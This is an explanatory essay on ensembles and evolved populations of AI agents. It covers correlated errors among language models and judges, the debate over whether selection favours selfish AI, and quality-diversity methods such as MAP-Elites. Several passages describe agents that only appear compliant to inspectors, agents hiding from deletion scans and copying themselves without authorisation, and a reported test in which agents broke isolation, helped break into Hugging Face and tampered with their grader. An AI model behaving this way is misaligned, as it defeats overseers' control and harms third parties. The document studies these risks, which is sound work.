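Instead of retraining one model, designers could combine models from different companies, which differ in their data and design. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are, using more than 350 of them. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33 per cent.

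Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with accuracy across 130 models, even after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. They also found that models used as judges favour models that make similar mistakes. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen's 41.

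Kohli's nine judges came from seven families, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of members, they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that the majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became more correlated.

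Models can all fail together even when the correlation between each pair's errors is low. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and every pair's errors have a correlation of zero. If the third model is wrong only when exactly one of the others is, the three never all fail at once. If it is wrong only when the others are both right or both wrong, all three fail together a quarter of the time.

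*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this risk in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with the roughly 2 per cent expected from their pairwise correlations. The 5.2 per cent figure rests on only 17 problems, but no vote or choice among the models' answers could have solved them.

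It is also hard to know which model to trust when they differ. In a separate test on mixed questions, the best of 15 models was right on 92.3 per cent of the questions, and at least one model was right on 96.7 per cent. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing a model for each question, but they achieved almost none of that potential gain.

Choosing dissimilar models may also help less than choosing accurate ones. Gorbett and colleagues express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

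p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' separate chances of accepting one. If both chances are 20 per cent and r is 0.36, both models accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent, while reducing each model's error rate to 15 per cent lowers it to 6.8 per cent.

In the experiments, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when judgements were read from the models' internal activity, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading that activity, shared mistakes rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

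Most of these studies tested answers to questions, so they don't directly measure how often two agents would take the same harmful action. But they do weaken the claim that separate training is enough to produce independent members, because models from different companies can still learn the same mistakes.

### Drawing an ensemble from an evolved population

Designers can also evolve the members of an ensemble. In 2005, David Pardoe, Michael Ryoo and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to control a pole whose tip had to follow a moving target. The pole could change length, and the best way to move it changed too. Their algorithm, NEAT, divides the population into species by network structure.

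After 150 generations, progress had levelled off. The researchers took the best network from each of eight species and evolved another network for 50 generations to choose which of the eight should act at each step. Performance improved immediately and significantly. The population evidently contained complementary skills, but this doesn't show that evolution lowered the correlation between its members. Showing that would require comparing the eight with networks trained separately using the same total amount of computation.

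Ordinary selection may do the opposite, because it makes the members close relatives. The final networks in Jaderberg and colleagues' population-based training, for example, shared a single ancestor. The members of Eisenstein and colleagues' weaker ensembles also came from a single pretrained model. An evolved population that converges on one family line may therefore have more correlated errors than networks trained from separate starting points.

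Designers can counter this by rewarding members for being different or for improving the group's combined performance. The varied members that Nisioti and colleagues evolved in DeepSea solved different tasks, which suggests that they also failed on different tasks, though it doesn't measure r.

The correlation formula shows how much individual accuracy designers could give up for such variety. If the variety lowered r from 0.6 to 0.3 in an ensemble of ten, the variance of the average would fall from 0.64σ² to 0.37σ². The average would still have a lower variance than before as long as each member's error variance rose by less than 73 per cent.

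An ordinary ensemble can also turn into an evolving population. If a company keeps replacing the ensemble's worst member with an altered copy of the best, it is practicing selection, and the members' errors will probably become more alike. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks lists ensembles among the reasons to expect variation among AI systems. Variation is one of his three conditions for natural selection. The other two are that successors resemble their predecessors and that variants spread at different rates.

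## The case that selection among AI agents is itself a danger

A population evolved to withstand changed objectives meets all three conditions by design. Hendrycks argues that the ordinary market for AI products will meet them too, and that the agents that spread will tend to be those that promote their own survival. If that is right, a population bred to survive changes of objective could also become good at surviving its designers' attempts to change it.

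### Why selfish traits should spread

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition pushes companies to give up control. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The agent doesn't have to intend this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males. This makes the mother ready to mate sooner, so genes for sparing the cubs die out.

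The three conditions come from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Hendrycks expects *variation* because companies, armies and private users will adapt agents to different jobs and place different limits on them. *Retention* is easy to satisfy because developers usually build a new agent from an old one, and even an agent trained from scratch reuses earlier data and designs. *Differential fitness* arises because customers adopt some agents more than others and competitors imitate the successful ones.

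Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait changes under selection. If offspring inherit the trait exactly, its average value z changes in one generation by

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here w is the number of copies an agent leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The formula doesn't involve genes, and it holds regardless of why the trait and the number of copies are correlated.

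Hendrycks compares an AI that is simple to switch off with one so entangled in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. Suppose a company has equal numbers of each. In every round it retires 20 per cent of the simple ones and 10 per cent of the entangled ones, then copies the survivors to restore the total. In the first round, the covariance between entanglement and survival is 0.025 and the mean survival rate, w̄, is 0.85, so the entangled share rises by 0.025/0.85, from 50 to 52.9 per cent. Although nobody prefers entangled agents and no agent tries to survive, the entangled share reaches 91 per cent after 20 rounds.

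Useful agents spread, but so do agents that only look useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. An agent that gains influence and resources gets more done, which encourages people to adopt it. Agents with looser limits also have an advantage, since one told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and sometimes more. Hendrycks adds that generosity is unstable, because a few selfish agents in a generous population will do better than the rest. Because evolution depends on the number of generations, agents that can copy themselves in minutes could change very quickly.

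Hendrycks accepts much of the case for a varied reserve. He compares a varied AI population to a field sown with several kinds of seed, which a single disease can't wipe out. But he sees this resilience as a reason the population would keep spreading, which is good only if people want it to.

The arithmetic is correct, but the prediction depends on what determines w. The entangled agents spread because the company let inconvenience influence which agents it retired. If it had deliberately retired the entangled agents first, the covariance would have been negative and they would have disappeared.

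### Breeding dogs and breeding AI

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich build their reply in *The Selfish Machine?* on this point. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as well as evolution in the wild does, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people kill dogs that attack humans or stop those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He uses a broad meaning, which includes selective breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, but his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

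They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the typical Darwinian case, changes are small and random, and each individual inherits from one or two parents. AI engineers, by contrast, redesign large parts of a system at once, borrow ideas from competing lineages, and can partly predict what a change will do. They argue that the more foresight guides the process, the less reason there is to expect the usual products of blind selection.

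Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By that test, AI systems have so far been domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, copy and withdraw. If agents began copying themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree that this could be a grave danger. They also warn that domesticated systems can be dangerous, since an army could select them for lethality, as people have bred dogs to fight.

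Even for animals, it is hard to say which populations are domesticated. Most house cats choose their own mates, and Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that none of the many existing definitions consistently separates domestic populations from others. For AI agents, it is more useful to ask who controls each step of reproduction than whether the population as a whole counts as domesticated.

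### Breeder and ecosystem conditions

The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. They call a scenario "breeder" when people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" when selection arises from an open environment. Genetic algorithms are a standard example of breeding. Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites that lived off other parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

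Müller and colleagues trust breeding less than Boudry and Friederich do. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers have mostly selected for traits that don't affect their control over the animals, such as milk yield. But developers select AI for intelligence, which could help an agent deceive them or escape.

Their other concern is that imperfect control selects for agents that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose agents have begun copying themselves without permission, and a scan deletes 99 per cent of ordinary agents but only half of those with a trick for hiding. If one agent in 10,000 has the trick at the start, hiders make up 0.5 per cent of the survivors after one scan, 20 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three. A weaker scan that deletes 60 per cent of ordinary agents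 and half of the hiders would leave hiders at about one in 5,000 after three rounds.

The strict scan is still better if the agents can't reproduce between scans. It leaves about 14 out of a million agents, while the weak scan leaves about 64,000. The strict scan becomes dangerous when those 14 can rebuild the population, because nearly all their descendants will be able to hide.

Müller and colleagues don't think such agents would need to match human intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it manipulates the behaviour of mammals. Evolving AI could also change faster than a virus, since agents can pass on what they learn and improve by design as well as by random mutation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the team wants people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

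### What each side would count as evidence

Boudry answered in *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary that *PNAS* published in July 2026, and at greater length online. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and that these programs are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster. He thinks a drive for dominance has to come from either programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

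The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents and has them produce modified versions of themselves. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that it is still selective breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring.

Models whose weights anyone can download, copy and alter are a harder case. Müller and colleagues think their spread looks more like ecology than husbandry, because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry compares it to the history of dogs and crops, which thousands of people bred without a central plan. He argues that having so many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all the lineages will turn out selfish. If some people breed AI to be addictive or to attack computers, he blames their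 intentions and not blind evolution.

The comparison to breeding works when somebody chooses each copy. A hobbyist who downloads a model because it writes good poetry acts like a breeder. But in the example of the entangled agents, a trait spread through many small decisions that nobody made with that trait in mind. A market can contain both kinds of selection, and the comparison doesn't show which is stronger.

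Before changing his mind about deception, Boudry would need to see deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, in an environment where deceptiveness was heritable and helped them to spread. He thinks deceptiveness currently hinders their spread, because companies retrain models that appear to deceive and select against the behaviour in later versions.

This holds only for deception that companies notice. Boudry and Friederich consider whether an agent might hide its selfishness to pass selection, and object that the argument is circular because such an agent must already be selfish. That is a good objection to the idea that selfishness originates in selection, but it doesn't rule out that training produces a few such agents by accident and selection then spreads them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a truly Darwinian version would need a gradual build-up over many generations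 without the designers ever responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, put more weight on what agents can do. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which the systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. They accept that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make an ecosystem possible. They also argue that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Since the harm could be irreversible, they would regulate before any sign of selection in the wild appears.

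Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years, with no knowledge of genetics. He adds that precaution can also cause harm, and blames opposition to nuclear power for many deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. The comparison with dogs is only partly reassuring, because one vicious dog can hurt only a few people before its owner stops it, while a flaw in a widely copied agent appears in every copy. Boudry still supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so the dispute is mainly about how close the danger is.

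An incident in the summer of 2026 fits neither account neatly. Brennan and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI placed about 1,200 agents in separate, isolated environments. The agents found a software registry they could all reach and used it as a message board. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

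This makes the chess comparison look weak, because a chess program can only choose moves. But it doesn't meet Boudry's standard. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, notes that the official reports contain no sign that the agents copied themselves. He thinks it more plausible that ideas spread as some agents persuaded others to join in. Selection may therefore act on messages and habits even when the number of agents stays the same.

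### How control can select for appearances

Lo and Zhao add human control to the evolutionary model from their work on bet hedging. They distinguish four heritable types of agent. Self-directed agents pursue their own ends, compliant agents do what people want, display agents only appear to, and escape agents reproduce through channels that people don't control. They find that a strong enough penalty on self-direction can make compliance the more successful trait, even when compliance has disadvantages of its own. The penalty has to be larger if people sometimes misclassify agents.

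For example, suppose a self-directed agent would leave 1.2 copies on average and a compliant one 1.0. If inspectors identify every agent correctly, compliant agents leave more copies than self-directed ones as long as the penalty removes more than 17 per cent of a penalised agent's copies. If inspectors catch only 70 per cent of self-directed agents and wrongly penalise 10 per cent of compliant ones, the penalty has to exceed 27 per cent.

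A display agent passes inspection as often as a compliant agent but avoids most of the burden of complying, so it would leave 1.15 copies. Inspectors penalise both types equally often, so the display agent does better than the compliant one however large the penalty is. Only a better inspection can reverse this advantage. An escape agent avoids the penalty altogether.

### Whether agents can police one another

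Chassang starts from the opposite assumption, that people have lost all control over which agents reproduce. He asks whether agents that began with good principles could hold one another to those principles. In his model, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and each must trade with an agent of the other kind to brew beer. An agent can send some of its beer to people or invest it in expansion. As old farms die, an agent's chance of acquiring a new one is proportional to the beer it invested.

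An agent that cares about people to degree α sends them a share s = α/(1+α) of its beer, so an agent with α = 1 gives away half and one with α = 0 keeps everything. If both trade equally often, the selfish agent expands twice as fast, and simple altruism dies out.

Agents can resist by refusing to trade with selfish partners. But if their rule is only "share, and trade only with those who share", an agent that shares but trades with anyone does just as well among them as they do. Its type can therefore spread by chance, giving selfish agents somebody to trade with. If the rule also forbids trading with these lax agents, the same problem recurs with agents that refuse selfish partners but still trade with lax ones. Chassang shows that no finite chain of such rules is evolutionarily stable, meaning that none can reliably resist rare invaders in a very large population. A recursive rule can,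 if it requires agents to share and to trade only with those that follow the same rule, including this requirement.

Its weakness appears when the enforcers are no longer a large majority. Suppose they make up a fraction p of the population and everyone else is selfish. An enforcer finds an acceptable partner with probability p and invests a share 1 − s of its beer, so its expected investment is p(1 − s). A selfish agent can trade only with other selfish agents and invests everything, which gives 1 − p. The enforcers expand faster only if

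p > 1/(2 − s)

Enforcers who give away half their beer must make up more than two-thirds of the population to survive. Below that share, each loss makes it harder for the remaining enforcers to find partners, and they die out. In a finite population where mutation never stops, chance will eventually push them below two-thirds.

Chassang therefore proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which share and exclude others only while they are a large enough majority. When they are few, they behave much like selfish agents, so they don't lose ground and may become a majority again by chance. With a suitable threshold, they prevail in the long run. The drawback is that people receive nothing from them while they are few.

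He also simulated the game with language-model agents that followed short written constitutions and revised them after each round. Simple altruism disappeared quickly. The recursive rule lasted longer but collapsed more steeply. The pragmatic rule sustained more sharing, and for longer, than the others he tried. Agents often lost the principles without deliberately betraying them, by merging them with advice about growth or replacing them with tips on which seeds to plant.

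These results depend on each agent seeing its partner's true principles before trading. Chassang thinks designers can choose to make those principles visible. If agents could display one constitution and follow another, enforcers would trade with selfish agents by mistake. The model also assumes that agents still need one another to produce anything. For a bred population, the model is best read as a warning about what might happen after control has failed.

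### Finishing the task or keeping the rule

*Alignment by Socialization* assumes that people can still decide what the environment rewards. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that sometimes has to choose between finishing its task and following a rule of conduct. They ask what kind of decision rule does well when agents reproduce as in the bet-hedging model.

In a training environment that rewards only finished tasks, agents that always finish the task take over, because any copy that stops to obey a rule leaves no offspring. The lineage that always finishes then dies out in the first generation that rewards good conduct.

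Giving the agent fixed weights for both aims avoids this, but the agent will then probably break the rule whenever the task is valuable enough, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. Suppose its chance of choosing the task over the rule is 1/(1 + e^(c − v)), where v is the weighted value of the task and c is the weighted value of the rule. If c is 3, the agent breaks the rule 12 per cent of the time when v is 1, half the time when v is 3 and 95 per cent of the time when v is 6.

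A third policy learns from experience how often people reward each choice in each kind of situation, which Brennan and colleagues call socialization. In a simple version, the agent's chance of putting the task first is

(1 + T) / (2 + T + C)

where T and C count the times that the environment has rewarded the task and the rule. After 98 rewards for keeping the rule and none for breaking it, the agent breaks it 1 per cent of the time. If it then goes into training that rewards only the task, it needs 98 further experiences before it breaks the rule half the time. An agent with 998 rewards for keeping the rule would need 998. But violations rise long before the halfway point. Ten experiences are enough to take the first agent from 1 to 10 per cent.

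How much an agent remembers also matters. If it remembers only its last 50 experiences, 25 bad ones bring it to the halfway point, however long people spent teaching it. Experiments with small neural networks suggested that retaining experience matters, though Brennan and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way. They add that a badly designed environment can socialise agents towards bad conduct just as effectively.

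This protection also makes it harder for agents to adapt when the objective changes. The agent that needs 998 experiences to abandon a good rule needs just as many to abandon an outdated one, and no amount of experience will change a built-in prohibition. Designers who expect their objective to change would therefore do better to fix a few rules that they expect to keep under any objective, and leave the rest open to learning.

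### What keeps a bred population under breeder conditions

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest checking a deployment for five properties that together make up a working evolutionary loop. The table applies these properties to a population that a program breeds inside a closed simulation.

| Property | In a closed breeding run | A deployment that changes this |
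|---|---|---|
| Creating new agents | Only the program makes copies | Agents can start other agents or rent servers |
| Inheritance | Parameters pass from parent to offspring | Agents leave notes, memories or tools that later agents use |
| Variation | The program mutates agents at a set rate | Agents rewrite their own instructions or code, or users merge and retrain them |
| Selection | The designers' fitness score decides | Survival depends on sales, engagement or avoiding removal |
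| Access to the outside | None | Agents can use browsers, cloud services or company systems |

Designers deliberately give a bred population inheritance, variation and selection, so its safety depends heavily on the other two rows. Safety has been easy to ensure in most experiments on evolved agents so far, because agents such as a cleaning-robot controller with two adjustable numbers, a simulated walker or a circuit of NAND gates can't copy themselves. A population of agents that write and run code is closed only if the designers have found every channel, and OpenAI's agents found one that its testers had missed.

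Breeder conditions still hold when a company sells access to a bred agent but decides which versions to copy. Publishing the agent's weights ends the company's control, and Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about whether other people's choices replace it. Letting evolution continue after deployment, as Lehman suggested for agents that must cope with drift, is riskier than breeding in a simulator. If customers' use of the agents determines their fitness and new generations arrive faster than anyone can review them, people may no longer direct the selection process, even if they still own it.

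The danger also depends on which version of the proposal designers adopt. Stored agents don't reproduce, so selection can't act on an archive that people draw on when the objective changes. A lineage that keeps evolving to stay adaptable goes through many more generations, each another chance for an unwanted trait to spread. Designers can stop such a lineage by ending the run, as long as they control the copying. If it reproduced on its own, the variety and quick recovery they had bred into it would make it harder to remove.

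## Whether useful variety survives selection and repays its cost

A designer who wants a reserve of varied agents first has to stop selection from destroying it. Selection copies the better agents and deletes the rest, so an ordinary evolutionary algorithm turns a varied population into near-copies of one agent, often long before the objective changes. The proof that populations can follow a moving target doesn't help, because it relies on many similar members close to the target.

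### How quickly one type takes over

Takeover time is the number of generations selection takes to fill a population with copies of its best member, without mutation or crossover. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb (1991) calculated it for several common ways of choosing parents.

In the simplest scheme, an agent's expected number of copies is proportional to its fitness. If one type has w times the fitness of all the others, each generation multiplies the ratio of its numbers to theirs by w. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter on natural selection, derives the same rule for genes. A type that starts with a share p₀ of the population reaches a share p after

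t = log[p(1−p₀) / (p₀(1−p))] / log w

generations. Going from 1 to 99 per cent of the population changes the ratio from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. A type with a 10 per cent advantage therefore needs log 9,801 / log 1.1, or about 96 generations. A type with double the fitness needs about 13.

Suppose a population of 1,000 cleaning robots is half fast and half quiet, and the fast ones score 10 per cent higher. The expected number of quiet robots is below one after 73 generations, and many evolutionary runs last for hundreds.

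Other schemes are harsher. In a two-way tournament, the program draws two agents at random and copies the better one. An agent of another type gets copied only if neither agent drawn is of the best type, so each generation squares the combined share of the other types. The best type grows from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in nine generations, whether its robots clean one square centimetre more than the others or twice as much floor.

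Chance also removes variety. Among equally fit agents, some leave more copies by luck, and eventually the descendants of one agent fill the population. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) proposes a "noise takeover time" as one measure of this effect.

Designers can slow a takeover by placing the agents on a grid and letting each compete only with its neighbours. In *Anisotropic selection in cellular genetic algorithms* (2008), copies of the best agent spread across such a grid at a roughly constant speed, so a larger grid takes longer to fill. The copies still fill it eventually, so the delay isn't enough if a reserve has to last until some unknown date.

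### Letting each kind compete with itself

Niching is the general name for rules that stop one kind of agent from crowding out the others. The term comes from ecology, where two species can coexist if they use different resources.

One such rule, fitness sharing, makes similar agents divide their score. Suppose fast robots score 12 and quiet ones 8, in a population of 100. With 90 fast robots and 10 quiet ones, each fast robot receives 12/90, or 0.13, and each quiet one receives 8/10, or 0.8. The quiet robots multiply until there are 60 fast and 40 quiet, when every robot receives 0.2. But a third kind that scored only 0.1 would get less than one place in the population. Fitness sharing therefore protects agents that are somewhat worse at the current objective, but not those that are nearly useless at it, even though one of those may be what is needed for a new objective.

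*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, the best-known quality diversity algorithm, which keeps the best agent of each kind even when that kind scores badly. The designer chooses a performance score and a few features in which agents should differ, then divides the range of each feature into intervals. Each cell of the resulting grid stores the best agent found so far with that combination of features.

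The four cleaning robots from the first toy example could start such a grid. The designer measures how noisy each robot is and whether it spends most of its time on open floor or along the walls. The numbers are fitness scores:

| | Quiet | Moderate | Loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly open floor | A: 9 | C: 12 | B: 10 |
| Mostly along walls | empty | empty | D: 3 |

The program then repeats four steps: it picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the robot in it, tests the copy, and finds the cell that matches the copy's behaviour. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring robot, the program stores the copy in it, in place of any robot already there. Otherwise the program deletes the copy.

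Suppose the first copy comes from D, makes moderate noise, cleans along the walls and scores 4. The program keeps it because its cell is empty, even though A, B and C all score higher. The second comes from C, but it is loud, stays on open floor and scores 9. The program deletes it because B already holds that cell with a score of 10. The third also comes from C, but it is quiet and scores 11, so it replaces A.

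All the cells share one search, so an improvement in one can lead to an improvement in another, as happened with C's quiet copy. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which a shared search produced better agents in each cell than separate searches did. Some cells may stay empty, either because no agent can have their combination of features or because the search never finds one.

### A damaged robot with 13,000 ways to walk

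The best-known test of such a reserve used a real six-legged robot. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted the robot to keep walking after damage nobody had planned for.

The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers determine how it walks. The researchers described each gait by the proportion of time that each of the six legs touches the ground. They allowed five values per leg, which gives 15,625 (5⁶) cells. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 of them, each with the fastest gait it found for that cell. This took 40 million simulated trials, or about two weeks on one computer.

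Trying all 13,000 gaits on the injured robot would take more than a day, so the robot uses the stored speeds as predictions and corrects them as it tests gaits. Suppose the most promising gait has a predicted speed of 0.30 metres per second but reaches only 0.10. The robot then lowers its predictions for similar gaits. If it estimates that the error for a gait predicted at 0.28 is half as large, it lowers that prediction by 0.10, to 0.18. A very different gait predicted at 0.25 keeps its prediction, so the robot tries a gait like that next. It stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed the robot still predicts for any gait.

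The researchers tested the robot undamaged, with four kinds of damage and with a makeshift repair. They made eight separate maps and ran each five times per condition, for 240 experiments. The table compares the median speed after adaptation with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
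| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute. In simulation, the same kind of search found no working gait when it ran over the 36 original numbers without a map.

This is strong evidence that a varied reserve can work, but the objective didn't change. The robot still had to walk fast, and it could measure its own speed, so it always had a trustworthy score. The map would suit some new objectives. If the owners wanted to spare one leg, they could look up gaits that hardly use it. But if they wanted the robot to be quiet, the map would contain a quiet gait only by luck, because noise was neither a feature nor part of the score.

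The method also needs a robot that can do the same thing in many ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) points out, about a closely related method, that behaviours that work well on an intact robot will still work after damage mainly in complex robots, such as humanoids and those with many legs. A two-wheeled robot that loses a wheel may have no other way to move.

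### A population inside one network

A single neural network can represent a varied population of agents. In *Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies*, Derek and Isola (2021) trained a network that takes three extra numbers as input, and each setting of those numbers produces a different policy.

The network could ignore the extra numbers and behave the same way every time, so Derek and Isola subtracted a penalty for similarity from the training reward. For any two settings of those numbers, the penalty is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies' action probabilities in the same situation. The penalty is 1 if the two policies are identical, and 0.17 if one turns left 90 per cent of the time and the other turns right 90 per cent of the time.

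The agents lived in Farmworld, a grid where they survived by taking food from chickens and towers. After training, Derek and Isola altered the world, froze the network and searched only for a better setting of the three numbers. For comparison, they retrained an ordinary network, with no similarity penalty, for ten times as many episodes. The table gives average lifetimes.

| Change | Ordinary network | After retraining for 2,000 episodes | Varied network after a search of 200 episodes |
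|---|---|---|---|
| A wall blocks the way to food | 40 | 40 | 47.5 |
| All food is in a far corner | 60 | 60 | 74 |
| Food is rich but returns slowly | 28.5 | 55.2 | 158 |

The third change gave the largest gain because the varied network already contained agents that waited until their health was low before eating. When Derek and Isola ran the same search on the ordinary network, the agent they found didn't ration its food.

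When food was poor and agents had to gather it quickly, the ordinary network did better. Derek and Isola suggest that this change was the most like the original training, so the varied network had lost some performance to variety that wasn't needed.

The varied network failed when the chickens were made poisonous, the change closest to a reversed objective. An agent that ignored chickens in the original world would have given up half its possible food, and the reward for being different was apparently too small to make up for that.

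Derek and Isola then trained the agents in another world, where the first food an agent ate became the only kind it could use. Many agents now specialised in towers, and a search of this population did find agents that survived among poisonous chickens. The variety became useful only after training had made it worthwhile to avoid chickens. Designers who don't know what will change could arrange such training only by luck.

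The variety added no training steps, since the varied network and the ordinary one both took 30 million. Derek and Isola produced it through gradient training and used evolutionary search only to choose among the network's policies. But those policies all share one set of parameters, so a flaw in the parameters could affect them all.

### Evolving objectives along with agents

In *Habitats*, a team at Google DeepMind goes further and evolves the objectives themselves, each paired with a policy trained on it. In every generation, the team scores every policy under every objective. A small table with invented scores shows how selection then works.

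| Policy | Reward for ascending cards | Reward for equal spacing | Reward for three of a kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ascending cards | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Trained on equal spacing | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Trained on three of a kind | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Random play | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third pairs of policy and reward survive because each policy scores higher under its own reward than the other policies and random play do. The first pair is removed, including its reward, because the policy trained on equal spacing scores higher under that reward than the first pair's own policy. A generalist displaced four specialists in the same way in one card-game run, so a population can lose variety even when its niches are protected.

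A language model then receives the table of scores, along with measures of the population's variety and skill. It chooses which rewards to combine or alter and where to try something new, and a second prompt turns each choice into code. The team compared this with two simpler methods. In direct mutation, the language model alters surviving rewards without being given the table. In independent generation, it writes new rewards without being given the survivors.

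The team ran each method three times in each of four simulated environments: a card game, a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a running cheetah. The cheetah populations included agents that galloped backwards, crawled on their bellies or jumped on the spot.

The test on ten new objectives used only the card game. At every step, a controller picked one of 15 frozen policies, and that policy chose the card action. A win rate of 50 per cent, with ties counted as half a win, means the controller did as well as a policy trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. Quality and diversity run from 0 to 1 and are averages over all four environments.

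| | *Habitats* | Direct mutation | Independent generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of each policy on its own reward | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Diversity of behaviour | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Win rate, controller trained for 5,000 episodes | 47% | 48% | 37% |
| Win rate, 10,000 episodes | 62% | 53% | 47% |
| Win rate, 20,000 episodes | 62% | 57% | 47% |

The difference in diversity is large, though each method's score depends on rewards it generated itself. The gain on new objectives is smaller. At 10,000 episodes, the lead over direct mutation amounts to two and a half of the 30 comparisons (ten objectives with three runs each). Compared with training from scratch, the average score was higher on three objectives, the same on five and lower on two.

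A controller can only choose among the actions its frozen policies would take, so it can't make up for a skill missing from its library. When the new task was to collect three matching cards, the controller with the *Habitats* library earned the full 10 points after 10,000 episodes. With the independently generated library, it earned 0.27 points, and doubling the training didn't help.

The team did not use the ten new objectives during evolution, but some of them closely resembled three of the evolved rewards, which were for three equal cards, a "sandwich" of two equal cards around a different one, and cards in ascending order. In a small card game, a population can come close to most of the objectives that people are likely to think of, but this is much less likely in an office or on the internet.

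Building the library took a lot of computation, which the comparison with training from scratch doesn't count. Each card policy took 20,000 episodes to train, so the 15 in a library took at least 300,000. If the library saves 10,000 episodes on each new objective, it must be used on 30 new objectives to make up for training those 15 policies alone. If near-equal results after 5,000 episodes are good enough, the saving rises to 15,000 and the number of objectives falls to 20. Both figures leave out the policies that selection discarded, the language model's work and the scoring of every policy under every reward. The saving may also be smaller than 10,000 episodes, because the team didn't report how well policies trained from scratch do with less training.

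### Language models with different priorities

Developers of language models face a milder kind of changed objective when they shift weight from one aim to another. For example, a company may want its model to be as helpful as possible to programmers but more cautious with the general public. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves a set of models that the company could choose from.

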